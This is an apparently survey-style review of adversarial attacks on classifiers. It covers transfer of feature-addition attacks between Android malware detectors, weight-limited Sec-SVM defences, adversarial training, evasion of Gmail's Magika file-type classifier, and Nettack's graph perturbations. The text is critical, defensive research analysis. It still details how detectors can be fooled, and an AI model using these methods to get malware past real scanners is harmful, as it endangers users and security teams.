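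### How attacks transferred between detectors

This table shows the percentage of malware that each of six targets missed after 30 additions computed on each source. The paper calls the average of such percentages a transfer rate, but they also count malware that the target missed before the attack and malware whose perturbations failed on the source.

| Source | Linear SVM, strong | Ridge, strong | RBF SVM, strong | Network, weak | Network, strong | Random forest |
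|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Linear SVM, weak | 25 | 31 | 13 | 70 | 34 | 5 |
| Linear SVM, strong | 90 | 25 | 64 | 84 | 90 | 11 |
| Logistic, weak | 31 | 47 | 15 | 82 | 48 | 6 |
| Logistic, strong | 74 | 47 | 40 | 92 | 82 | 8 |
| Ridge, weak | 10 | 52 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Ridge, strong | 19 | 99 | 8 | 45 | 22 | 4 |
| RBF SVM, weak | 47 | 19 | 31 | 82 | 62 | 10 |
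| RBF SVM, strong | 88 | 20 | 67 | 87 | 90 | 15 |
| Network, weak | 66 | 26 | 39 | 90 | 78 | 9 |
| Network, strong | 88 | 19 | 63 | 89 | 91 | 13 |

A linear model can be a very effective source for attacking a network. Attacks crafted on the strongly regularised linear SVM got 90% of the malware past the strongly regularised network, compared with 91% for attacks crafted on a second network with the same settings and 97% for a white-box attack. Attacks crafted on the network worked about equally well against the linear SVM. When the budget was small, the linear source was slightly less effective than the second network. With five additions, the share of malware the network missed rose from 11% to 27% with the linear source, 30% with the second network and 35% with a white-box attack.

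How strongly the source was regularised mattered more than whether it was linear. The strongly regularised network missed only 34% of attacks from the weakly regularised linear SVM. It missed 78% of those from a weakly regularised network, still less than from the strongly regularised linear SVM. Averaged over all 12 targets (the ten detectors above and two random forests), strong regularisation raised the missed share from 43% to 62% for attacks from the linear SVM, from 25% to 44% for ridge, and from 58% to 62% for the network. The increase appeared in at least nine of ten repetitions for every algorithm. Weakly and strongly regularised sources had the same budget for changes, so the increase does not come from making more of them.

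The source model also doesn't need much training data. When the strongly regularised linear SVM was trained on only a fifth of its apps, 89% of the malware perturbed against it still evaded the strongly regularised network. An attacker who knows which features the detector uses and can collect a few thousand labelled apps would therefore not need to query the detector.

These results help explain why Charles and colleagues, who did not vary the regularisation, found that linear SVMs made poor sources for attacking networks on digits. In the experiment on 8s and 9s, with a shift of length 2, attacks from the weakly regularised linear SVM made the strongly regularised network misclassify only 12% of digits. Attacks from the strongly regularised SVM raised this to 59%, close to the 58% for attacks from a second network with the same settings. This supports the suggestion that a weakly regularised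 SVM gives more weight to details that a network may not learn.

A detector that is easy to fool with white-box attacks can still resist transferred ones. With five white-box additions, the weakly regularised ridge classifier missed 99% of malware, the highest share of any detector. But 30 additions computed on the strongly regularised network raised its missed share only from 8% to 13%. The alignment between these two models was just 0.03, so ridge seems to have been vulnerable in directions that few of the other models shared. Attacks computed on the weakly regularised ridge also transferred poorly. The strongly regularised RBF SVM missed only 3% of the malware they altered, compared with 8% of the original samples. Demontis and colleagues do not explain why ridge differs so much from the other linear models.

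Ridge is also an exception to the advice to regularise the source. Against strongly regularised ridge, the weakly regularised linear SVM and network were better sources than their strongly regularised versions, though none of these attacks succeeded often.

### How well alignment predicted the transfer

Demontis and colleagues compared alignment with two outcomes across the 100 source-target pairs without random forests. The first outcome, the similarity between the perturbations computed on the two models, had a correlation of 0.91 with alignment. This is unsurprising, because an attack that follows the gradient will produce similar perturbations when the gradients are similar.

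The second, more informative outcome is the share of malware the target misses under the transferred attack, divided by the share it misses under the white-box attack, with five additions. Its correlation with alignment was 0.69, so alignment accounted for about half of the variation. The reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁰, but it probably overstates the evidence because the 100 pairs reuse the same ten kinds of model.

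The ratio is also a flawed measure of transfer because it counts malware that the target already missed without an attack. The strongly regularised linear SVM missed 12% with no attack and 27% under the white-box attack, so a transferred attack that did nothing would still score 0.44. The same attack would score only 0.13 on the weakly regularised linear SVM, which went from 13% to 98%. Subtracting the original misses from both figures before dividing would have been better. The overlap of the models' top features, which matters more than the cosine at a budget of five, may also explain part of the remaining variation.

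Alignment helps explain why regularised sources did better. For all five algorithms, the strongly regularised source had the higher average alignment with the targets. The averages were 0.33 compared with 0.20 for the linear SVM, for example, and 0.35 compared with 0.15 for ridge.

### Why random forests resisted these attacks

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which tests one feature at a time. It has no useful input gradient, so Demontis and colleagues tested forests only as targets. On malware, forests were by far the hardest targets to fool. Even attacks from the best source model, with 30 features added, raised the share of malware they missed only from 5% to 15%.

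The result was the opposite on the handwritten digits. Transferred shifts of length 1 made the forests misclassify 43% to 54% of the images, far more than a white-box attack of the same size achieved on the networks. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a 9 otherwise. The attack brightened that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output from 9 to 8. A dense attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in most trees.

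Adding a few features to an app leaves the results of most of a forest's tests unchanged. Suppose each of the forest's 30 trees tests 20 of the 5,000 features to reach its decision. Thirty features added at random would include at least one of a given tree's 20 only about 11% of the time, so they would affect about three trees. A real attacker affects more trees by picking informative features, which the trees also test more often. Because the features are yes-or-no, an attacker also can't use tiny changes to push a value across a threshold.

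This protection depends on what the attacker can change. Random forests did very badly in the text-message experiments by Chiuseni and colleagues, where edits could make most of a message's words unrecognisable. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, 2026) attacked a Windows malware detector that describes each program by 30 features, such as file size and byte statistics. They trained a small neural network to imitate a random forest, then computed attacks on the network. Shifting every feature by 0.15 standard deviations raised the forest's error rate from 11.8% to 52.9%. The attack treated counts, such as the number of imported libraries, as if they could change by fractions.

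Alevcan and colleagues also found that this single-step attack transferred better than one that took ten smaller steps. They argue that the longer search overfitted the source, but their figures do not support this. Dividing the success rate on the forest by the published transferability score gives a success rate on the source of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, so the ten-step attack shows no sign of having fitted the source more closely. Its perturbations were also about 21% shorter on average, which may be why fewer of them transferred.

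A random forest that resists transferred attacks may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports on a random forest that classified web addresses with 95.9% accuracy. A purely gradient-based attack could not run on the forest, but a stronger attack called CAA reduced its accuracy to 48.3%. For this reason, *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) treats its robustness figures for tree models as upper bounds. The same caution applies to the forests trained on DREBIN, because no one computed an attack on them directly.

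### Later tests of the three quantities

Later studies, mostly of image classifiers, also find that alignment matters, but that it is not enough to predict transfer. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) stopped training the sources early, which has an effect similar to regularisation. For every pair of models tested, the more similar the gradients were, the lower the target's accuracy was under attack. But the similarity often stayed high after transfer had peaked, so something else must have made the later versions worse sources.

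The smoothness of a classifier's function is a likely reason why some classifiers make better sources. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) treats smoothness and gradient similarity as separate causes of transfer, and finds that penalising large gradients during training generally makes a source smoother. An attacker cannot measure how similar a source's gradients are to those of an unknown target, but can compare sources with one another. By the triangle inequality for angles, if two sources' gradients are each within 30° of the target's, they are within 60° of each other.

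Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gradient at the original input is the wrong place to measure alignment. One of them, *FlyHack*, found that attacks transferred half the time between convolutional networks of the same size, even though the average cosine between their gradients was −0.08. The linear approximation predicts almost no transfer at that value. But the comparison covers only 24 outcomes, so the 50% figure is very uncertain.

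*The Scissors Effect* (2026) examined a common trick for improving transfer, averaging the source's gradient over randomly resized copies of the image. The trick improves transfer from some sources but reduces it from others. For eight pairs of source and target, the change in alignment at the original image never had the same sign as the change in transfer. Averaging alignment over all the steps of the attack made the signs match for all eight pairs.

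This probably matters even more for discrete changes, because each step is large. The gradient alignments for DREBIN were measured on unaltered apps. That makes no difference between two linear models, but it may be misleading for the networks. Comparing the gradients again after each addition would be a better test.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines what makes models' gradients align, using small networks that represent features as overlapping directions. When correlations in the training data led the networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the features were uncorrelated and the networks arranged them differently. If detectors behave similarly, training them on apps from the same population should make their weaknesses more alike, and changing the random initialization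 would do little to make those weaknesses differ.

Evidence also supports the prediction that a fragile source has no advantage. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 image classifiers, all trained with some defence, by their robustness to white-box attacks. A model's robustness was not consistently related to how well attacks computed on it transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. This is consistent with the advantage of regularised sources on DREBIN, because the 68 classifiers differ in more than one training setting.

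Linear models still work well as sources against newer targets. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacked large language models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. Averaged over eight combinations of model and dataset, attacks computed on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 50.1% for attacks computed on XGBoost, a tree-based model. Logistic regression was the best of the three sources tested on one dataset (56.6%, compared with about 48% for both XGBoost and a neural network) and ranked second on another.

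How well the source model fits the data can affect the direction in which attacks appear to transfer better. In Islam and Shihavuddin's power-grid experiments, a poorly fitted neural network made attacks seem to transfer over four times as strongly in one direction as in the other. The difference disappeared when the network was fitted properly. They also found a more extreme case of the pattern seen with ridge. A transferred attack lowered one kernel SVM's F1 score only from 0.56 to 0.52, where guessing would give about 0.50, while an attack computed on that SVM itself lowered it to 0.01.

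A defender who tests a detector with a single source could therefore conclude that it is safe when it is not. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) recommends using at least one source that resembles the detector and one that does not. It proposes measuring resemblance by comparing the models' internal responses to the same inputs, which also works for models with different input features, where gradient alignment is undefined. The paper does not test the method, and the thresholds it suggests come from image networks. The results on DREBIN suggest including a strongly regularised linear SVM, since it was one of the best sources and takes little compute to train.

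## Malware detectors trained to resist feature changes

Strong regularisation made linear SVMs much harder to fool in the DREBIN transfer experiments, so a linear detector's weakness depends partly on how it learns its weights. Demontis and colleagues had already used this idea in 2017 to design the Sec-SVM, a linear detector whose training limits how large any single weight can become.

### A limit on every weight

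Drebin's ordinary SVM chooses its weights w and constant b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is +1 if training app i is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The sum adds a loss for every app whose score is not at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The first term is the regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the list of weights, and C sets the balance between the two. The Sec-SVM minimises the same quantity but also requires

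L ≤ wₖ ≤ U for every feature k,

where L is a negative number and U a positive one.

The ordinary penalty suits attacks that shift every feature slightly, but it does less against attacks that flip a few features completely. Suppose one detector has a single weight of 2 and another has four weights of 1. Both sets of weights have a Euclidean length of 2, so the ordinary penalty is the same for both, but one flip can change the first detector's score by 2 and the second's by only 1. Demontis and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that matches penalties to types of attack. For attacks that change a few features completely, the right quantity to penalise is the largest absolute weight.

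Suppose a malicious app has a margin of 2.0. If the attacker's two best flips reduce the margin by 1.2 and 0.9, they total 2.1 and the app evades detection. If every flip reduces it by 0.24, eight flips total only 1.92 and the attacker needs nine. In general, if no flip can reduce the margin by more than u, the detector still catches an app with margin M after any number of flips smaller than M/u.

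Limiting the weights helps only if the margins don't shrink in proportion. The training loss discourages such shrinking by penalizing any app that scores less than 1 on the correct side. With small weights, the detector can reach that score only by adding up many features. For example, if the upper limit is 0.1 and the constant is zero, a malicious app needs at least ten features that count towards malware to score 1. Apps with fewer informative features will fall short, which is one way the limit could reduce accuracy on unaltered apps.

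Demontis and colleagues tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and lower limits of the same sizes. They chose the pair with the highest value of

detection rate without an attack + 0.01 × average detection rate under attack.

With this weighting, a gain of 50 percentage points under attack counts only as much as a gain of half a point without an attack. The choice of limits therefore strongly favoured ordinary accuracy, and a defender more worried about attacks could have chosen tighter ones.

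### How much the limit helped

Demontis and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, described by the 10,000 features whose frequencies differed most between malware and benign apps. They repeated the experiment ten times and compared detection rates at the threshold where each detector flags 1% of benign apps. An attacker who knew the weights could reduce the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing only two features per app. For the Sec-SVM, the same reduction took 15 changes. They call this an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give 7.5 times.

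The Sec-SVM's weights were much more even than the ordinary SVM's, as intended. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the Sec-SVM. The feature that the attack changed most frequently made up 0.25% of the total absolute weight in the ordinary SVM and 0.04% in the Sec-SVM. If the weights were perfectly even, each of the 10,000 features would make up 0.01%.

An older way to even out the weights is to average many linear SVMs. Demontis and colleagues averaged 50, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features. The average is still a linear model, but it spreads its weight over more features, because an SVM trained without one useful feature has to rely on others. The largest weight fell to about 1, and this detector was less robust than the Sec-SVM.

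The Sec-SVM's training gave larger weights to features typical of malware than to features typical of benign apps, so the attack mostly removed features, whereas it mostly added them against the other two detectors. The average largest weight suggests that the upper limit was usually 0.5. If so, the lower limit must usually have been −0.1, the only option smaller in magnitude, and adding a feature would lower the malware score by at most 0.1. Removing features is more likely to break an app than adding them, so a count of 15 changes may understate how hard the Sec-SVM is to evade in practice.

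Training for resistance reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The averaged SVMs detected the most unaltered malware, more than 96%, and the ordinary SVM and the Sec-SVM detected slightly less. Demontis and colleagues plot this difference without stating a figure, and describe the Sec-SVM as "only slightly worsening the detection rate". Spreading weight across features also makes decisions harder to explain. Drebin lists the features that contributed most to each decision, and this list explains less when thousands of features have similar weights.

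They also trained a Sec-SVM using only features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. Attackers can rarely remove these features without breaking the app. This version detected significantly less malware even before an attack, so the features hardest to remove did not carry enough information by themselves.

Evenly distributed weights cannot protect a detector whose features are all easy to imitate. One of the attacks, which Demontis and colleagues call mimicry, ranks features by how much their frequency differs between malware and benign apps. This difference also determines the class-mean shift of Tramèr and colleagues. Mimicry does not use the detector's weights and was less effective for a given number of changes. After enough changes, however, the altered malware had almost the same features as benign apps, so no classifier, linear or not, could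 reliably separate the two.

The Sec-SVM and the ordinary SVM are both linear and learned from the same apps, yet evading the Sec-SVM took 7.5 times as many feature changes. Much of the ordinary SVM's weakness therefore came from how it learned its weights. This also limits the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear models cannot learn to resist adversarial examples, because training can force an attacker to change many more features.

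### Attacks on real apps

Counting changed features assumes that the attacker can flip each one independently. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) instead tests both the ordinary Drebin SVM and the Sec-SVM with an attack that modifies the apps themselves. The attacker knows the detector's weights and inserts pieces of code from benign apps into malware. The inserted code never runs, so the malware should behave as before. The researchers also installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, although this could not test everything each app does.

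A piece of code usually adds several features, some that make the app look more benign and some that make it look more malicious, so the attack selects pieces by their total effect on the score. Evenly spread weights can therefore be less of an obstacle than the number of flips suggests. Suppose each feature shifts the score by 0.24, and one piece of code adds six features that help the attack and two that hinder it. Its net gain is 4 × 0.24, or 0.96. Three such pieces with no features in common gain 2.88, enough to overcome the margin of 2.0, which would take nine flips if features were changed separately.

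The paper reports that the attack could produce an evasive version of every malware sample in its experiments. The Sec-SVM's weights force the attacker to change more features, but the difficulty of the attack depends on how many pieces of code are needed and how much they alter the app. A detector can therefore require several times as many feature changes and still fail on every sample if attackers can add enough code.

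Feature-level results are still useful because they show which detector's decision takes more evidence to change. But they can overstate how much more effort it takes to evade that detector. They can also underestimate robustness, because some combinations of features may not correspond to any working app. A detector's robustness to real apps depends on which features occur together in available code, and neither the largest weight nor the number of flips measures that.

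*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* attacked a linear model because earlier research had found that Drebin, a linear detector, could match the best Android detectors if retrained often. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) still trains its detectors on Drebin's features and describes them as a common benchmark.

### Adversarial training with discrete changes

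Limiting the weights is closely related to adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered inputs that keep their correct labels. The aim is to minimise the loss after the worst change the attacker could make. For a linear model with K independent flips, the worst-case margin is the original margin minus the sum of the K largest gains the attacker can get from single flips.

The two models with a margin of 2.0 both have zero loss on the original app. The worst two flips reduce the first model's margin to −0.1, which gives an SVM loss of 1.1, but reduce the second model's only to 1.52, so its loss stays at zero. Training on the worst case therefore penalises the first model for relying on two features. The Sec-SVM's limits push the weights in the same direction without constructing any altered apps.

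A network has no fixed weight for each feature, so limiting its internal weights one by one does not directly limit the effect of flipping a feature. Adversarial training still works in principle, but finding the worst discrete change requires a search. The network learns to resist the changes this search finds but may remain vulnerable to others.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tested networks' vulnerability to adversarial changes and several possible defences on DREBIN. They trained networks with one to four hidden layers on all 545,333 features in their version of the dataset. Their white-box attack added at most 20 manifest features to each app, recomputing the network's gradient after each addition. They calculated the success rate only over malware that the network had detected before the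 attack.

The table shows some of the networks. The second column gives the share of malware in each batch of training apps, and the last gives the average number of features added.

| Units in each hidden layer | Malware in training batches | Benign apps flagged | Attack success | Features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 1.9% | 81.9% | 11.5 |
| 10, 10 | 40% | 4.9% | 55.9% | 16.1 |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 5.1% | 84.1% | 11.5 |
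| 200, 10 | 40% | 5.8% | 35.3% | 17.8 |
| 200, 200 | 10% | 0.3% | 78.3% | 11.0 |
| 200, 200 | 40% | 3.2% | 64.0% | 14.8 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 40% | 1.9% | 71.3% | 13.1 |
| 200, 200, 200, 200 | 40% | 2.1% | 62.7% | 14.6 |

Depth did not determine how easy a network was to fool. The attack's success rate ranged from 35% to 84% against networks with two hidden layers, and every result for networks with one, three or four layers fell within that range. For networks with two layers of ten units each, increasing the share of malware in the training batches from 40% to 50% raised the success rate from 56% to 84%. How a network learned therefore mattered at least as much in these tests as how many layers it had, just as the learning method mattered for the two linear SVMs.

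Some of the apparent robustness may come from the position of each network's decision boundary between malware and benign apps. The hardest network to fool flagged 5.8% of benign apps, compared with the 1% allowed in the Sec-SVM experiments. Malware usually lies further from the boundary when a detector flags apps more readily, so the attacker has to change more features. This is not the whole explanation, because the easiest network to fool flagged 5.1%. But because the false-positive rates differ from those in the Sec-SVM experiments, these success rates cannot be used to rank the networks against the Sec-SVM. Grosse and colleagues also did not attack a linear detector under the same conditions.

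### Attempts to harden the networks

One proposed defence was to give the network fewer features, so that the attacker would have fewer to change, but this usually made the network weaker. Training only on manifest features raised the attack's success to as much as 99%, compared with about 62% for the ordinary network. Grosse and colleagues explain that each remaining feature has a larger effect on the output, which is the same problem that large weights cause in a linear model. Training only on manifest features may also have helped the attacker for a simpler reason, which is that it discarded the evidence from an app's code. The attacker could not change that evidence, because the attack could add only manifest features.

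They also selected features by how much information each gave about the label. Networks using up to about 1,600 of the most informative features were easier to fool than the original, with attacks succeeding at least 70% of the time. At around 1,700 features, the success rate fell to about 60%, close to that for the original network, but results varied widely between similar models. With large sets of uninformative features, attacks succeeded 82% of the time on average. The aim of using these sets was to give the network many equally important features, but a network may not depend equally on features that are equally informative. Weak features may also leave each prediction with a smaller margin.

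Another defence, called distillation, trains a second network to reproduce the first network's probabilities instead of the original labels. In the best case it reduced the attack's success rate to 38.5%, compared with about 5% in earlier work on images. The second network also missed considerably more unaltered malware.

Grosse and colleagues used only brief adversarial training. They altered malware to evade a trained network, added 20, 100 or 250 of these samples to a batch, and trained the network for one more round. When training batches contained 30% malware, adding 100 samples reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but adding 250 raised it to 79%. With 50% malware, adding 250 samples reduced the rate only from 69% to 68%.

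They describe the benefit as consistent, but the evidence is weak. The starting figure of 73% is ten percentage points higher than the 63% their main results give for a network with the same settings, and that gap is larger than any improvement from the extra training. The experiment also did not keep generating new attacks as the network changed during training. A full test would do this, because a network can learn to resist one set of altered apps and develop weaknesses elsewhere.

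Like Goodfellow and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues write that networks, unlike linear models, can become resistant through training. Their own results on Android malware, together with those for the Sec-SVM, suggest the opposite. One extra round of adversarial training barely helped the network, while limiting the weights made the linear model much more resistant. This does not show that networks are harder to protect, because the comparison is between a weak form of adversarial training and a carefully designed linear method.

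### A file classifier in Gmail

Much more recently, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training throughout a network's training. The study examined Magika, a convolutional network that helps Gmail identify file types. Gmail uses the file type to choose a suitable malware scanner for an attachment, so a misidentified malicious file can go to the wrong scanner. Magika does not decide whether a file is malicious. It reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and each byte has 256 possible values.

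The experiments used 1,130 files of 113 types. Google had published the weights of Magika, its file-type classifier, and Gmail initially used the same weights, so anyone could compute a white-box attack. An attacker who could change any byte fooled the classifier about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes. When the changed files had to remain valid, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success on each of seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, the researchers confirmed that a malicious file altered in this way could reach an account they controlled.

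To test transfer, the researchers kept the target's weights private and trained other copies of Magika as sources, using different random starts and a different order of training data. Ten-byte attacks computed on a single copy succeeded 35% of the time. Attacks computed on several copies together worked much better, and with enough copies the results approached those of a white-box attack. A low transfer rate from one source therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could train more copies.

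For adversarial training, the researchers taught a new private model to give the correct types to both original files and files altered to fool the public model. They altered files at every training step, with a limit of 5, 10 or 15 bytes. The table shows the private model's accuracy on unaltered files.

| Limit during adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% |
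| 10 bytes | 97% |
| 15 bytes | Below 90% |

Raising the limit on changes during training let the model withstand more of them, but once an attacker exceeded that limit, the success rate rose to nearly 100%. This is far above the 35% for a single copy without adversarial training, so the two figures probably come from attacks of different strength. They are not a clean before-and-after comparison, but they show that protection against ten changed bytes is little evidence of protection against more.

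An attacker has no particular reason to stop at ten changes. A person might notice if someone replaced half the words in a review, but a malicious file only has to keep working, and most common formats have far more than 15 bytes that an attacker can change without breaking the file. The loss of accuracy also matters at Gmail's scale, because going from 99% to 97% triples the number of ordinary files that the model misidentifies.

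Another limitation is that the training used changes computed on the public model, which may not be the worst changes for the private one. The private model could therefore learn to resist those changes but remain vulnerable to others. Nasr and colleagues also point out that an attacker could train source models in the same way. They did not pursue the defence further.

They then tried to reduce transfer directly by fine-tuning the public model so that its input gradients were less aligned with the private model's. This barely affected accuracy and reduced transfer when attackers used only the public model. But attackers who trained more models with the same method could again find changes that worked on the private model.

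The defence Google deployed uses one round of a standard encryption method, with a secret key, to scramble the bytes before the network reads them. The attacker can train models with other keys, but those models receive differently scrambled inputs and learn different patterns. Even with 512 source models and 50 changed bytes, attacks succeeded only about 20% of the time. Some of these successes may have been ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random can also confuse the classifier. One round had little effect on accuracy, but more rounds reduced it substantially.

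This defence relies on the attacker not having the key. Nasr and colleagues note that someone with full access to the private model could still fool it, and that an attacker who makes many queries might also succeed. The Sec-SVM's figure of 15 changes, by contrast, comes from an attack by someone who knows every weight. The key makes it harder to find changes that transfer, while the Sec-SVM's limit on weights makes each change less effective.

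## Graph changes computed on a linearised network

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, removed the nonlinear step from a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph. They then used the resulting linear model to find changes that would fool the full network. Their source was therefore simpler than the target, whereas Nasr and colleagues trained sources as similar as possible to their target, Gmail's file classifier.

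A graph is a set of nodes with links between them. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper, and a link joins two papers if one cites the other. Each paper has features recording which words appear in its abstract, and a label giving its topic. A node classifier learns from a few labelled papers and predicts the topics of the rest. The links help because papers mostly cite others on the same topic.

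A link is either present or absent, so adding or removing one is a discrete perturbation, like adding a permission to an Android app. Drebin scores each app separately, but a graph network also uses a paper's neighbours, so an attacker can change the prediction for one paper by altering others.

### Removing the nonlinear step

The network was a graph convolutional network (GCN) with one hidden layer. It computes

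Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂),

where Z contains each node's topic probabilities. X has one row of features per node, W₁ and W₂ contain the learned weights, and σ is the nonlinear step, usually ReLU. Â represents the links. Its entry for two linked nodes u and v is 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ is one more than the number of links u has, and its entry for u itself is 1/dᵤ. Multiplying by Â mixes each node's values with those of its neighbours, and doing this twice also brings in the neighbours' neighbours.

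Without σ, W₁ and W₂ combine into a single set of weights W, and the topic scores before the softmax become

Â²XW.

The source model scores each paper's words for every topic (XW). To classify a paper, it adds up the scores of all papers within two links of it, using weights that depend only on the links (Â²). The attacker tries to raise the highest score of any wrong topic relative to the score of the correct one. The source model misclassifies the paper once a wrong topic scores higher than the correct one.

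The source is linear in the words but not in the links. If the links stay fixed, adding word i to paper u changes the difference between a given wrong topic and the correct one, for the attacked paper v, by

(Â²)ᵥᵤ × (the weight of i for the wrong topic − its weight for the correct topic).

Each word therefore has a fixed gain, as in any linear model. The gain from a link depends on the other links in the graph, because Â² multiplies links together and each new link changes the weights of the existing ones.

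In a made-up example, paper A is about neural networks and has a link to paper B, while paper C is about theory and has no links. Subtracting each paper's neural-network score from its theory score, both based only on its words, gives −0.4 for A, −0.6 for B and 1.5 for C. The attacker wants the source model to label A as theory.

| Change | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
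| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Remove the link between A and B | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Delete a word from A, raising its own score to 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Add a link between A and C | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Adding the new link gains 0.63, which is enough by itself. It also lowers the weight of A's own words, so deleting the same word afterwards would gain 0.27 instead of 0.30.

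The attack, called Nettack, scores every permitted change in this way, makes the best one, and repeats until its budget is used up. A formula updates Â² after each link change, so Nettack can use the exact effect on the source model instead of a gradient estimate. Zügner and colleagues found that the gradient for a link sometimes had the wrong sign. But the search is greedy, so it can miss combinations of link changes that work only together.

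### Keeping the changes inconspicuous

The budget for each attacked node was its number of links plus two. Zügner and colleagues added two further limits. The first keeps the graph's distribution of links per node almost unchanged. They fit a power law to this distribution before and after a change, and reject the change if a statistic comparing the two fits reaches about 0.004. The test is so strict that two random samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time.

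The second limit allows the attacker to add a word to a paper only if it tends to occur with words already there. Deleting words needs no such check. Without this limit, the attack on neural-network papers used words such as "david", which never appeared in the other abstracts on that topic. With it, the attack used words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

The first limit does more to hide changes in the graph as a whole than changes to the attacked paper. The budget is large enough to remove all of a paper's links and add two misleading ones. The paper's topic would stay the same, but anyone comparing its old and new reference lists would notice the difference. The budget also takes most attacks well past the source's decision boundary. On one citation graph, fooling the source took about three changes on average, while a paper with the average number of links (5.7) had a budget of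 nearly eight.

### Transfer to three kinds of graph model

Zügner and colleagues used two citation graphs, Cora-ML (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110 papers), and PolBlogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs. They tested the changes on the full GCN, on a column network, which is a different kind of graph neural network, and on DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from the links alone. Logistic regression then classifies the DeepWalk vectors.

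They attacked 40 nodes in each of five random splits of the data, choosing only nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the percentage of these nodes that each target model misclassified after training on the altered graph. In the indirect attack, the attacker could alter only five randomly chosen neighbours of the attacked node. The random attack added links to random nodes with a different label.

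| Graph | Target | No attack | Random links | Indirect Nettack | Direct Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 10 | 39 | 33 | 99 |
| Cora-ML | Column network | 16 | 48 | 32 | 83 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 18 | 54 | 41 | 98 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 12 | 40 | 38 | 98 |
| Citeseer | Column network | 24 | 48 | 46 | 80 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 29 | 62 | 52 | 99 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 7 | 64 | 14 | 94 |
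| PolBlogs | Column network | 8 | 44 | 38 | 53 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 37 | 70 | 9 | 94 |

The direct attack transferred almost perfectly to the GCN and DeepWalk, and less well to the column network. But random links also did a lot of damage, so the error rate alone overstates what the linearised network contributed. The error rate under Nettack was 60 percentage points higher than under random links for the GCN on Cora-ML, but only nine points higher for the column network on PolBlogs.

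Indirect attacks were much weaker. On PolBlogs, one of them even reduced DeepWalk's error rate from 37% to 9%, which Zügner and colleagues do not explain.

The attacker also knew the whole graph and the labels used for training. When Nettack had access only to the 10% of Cora-ML closest to the attacked node, direct attacks still did considerable damage. Indirect attacks needed about 75% of the graph.

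### Changing the graph before or after training

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the target has finished training, so the target's weights stay fixed. Almost all the attacks on text and malware described so far are of this type. In a poisoning attack, the target trains on the altered graph, so its weights can change too. Poisoning is a natural threat in node classification because the model usually trains on the whole graph, including unlabelled nodes.

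Nettack computes its changes on a source model trained on the original graph, then leaves them in place while the target trains. It does not predict how retraining will change the target. Zügner and colleagues tested the GCN with and without retraining, and direct attacks fooled it on almost every node even after retraining. One likely reason is that a few altered links hardly affect what a model learns from thousands of others, while the attacked node still has the wrong neighbours.

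Retraining helped the attacker in later tests by Ngo, Alom and colleagues (*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, 2026). On average across three citation graphs and four kinds of network, a single change by Nettack caused errors on 27.8% of nodes without retraining and 32.5% with it.

### Why a linear source was good enough

The GCN has only one nonlinear step, so it resembles its linearised version more closely than most deep networks resemble a linear model. The source and target models also use the same links. In the formula for the gain from a word, the first factor depends only on the links, so it is the same for any network that mixes neighbours in this way. The second factor depends on learned weights, which can differ between models.

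*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar split to explain when feature changes computed on a GCN transfer. On Cora-ML, where the models had learned similar weights, other architectures lost 97.5% to 101.6% as much accuracy under the attack as the GCN did. On graphs with binary features, where the weights differed more, they lost 21% to 69% as much.

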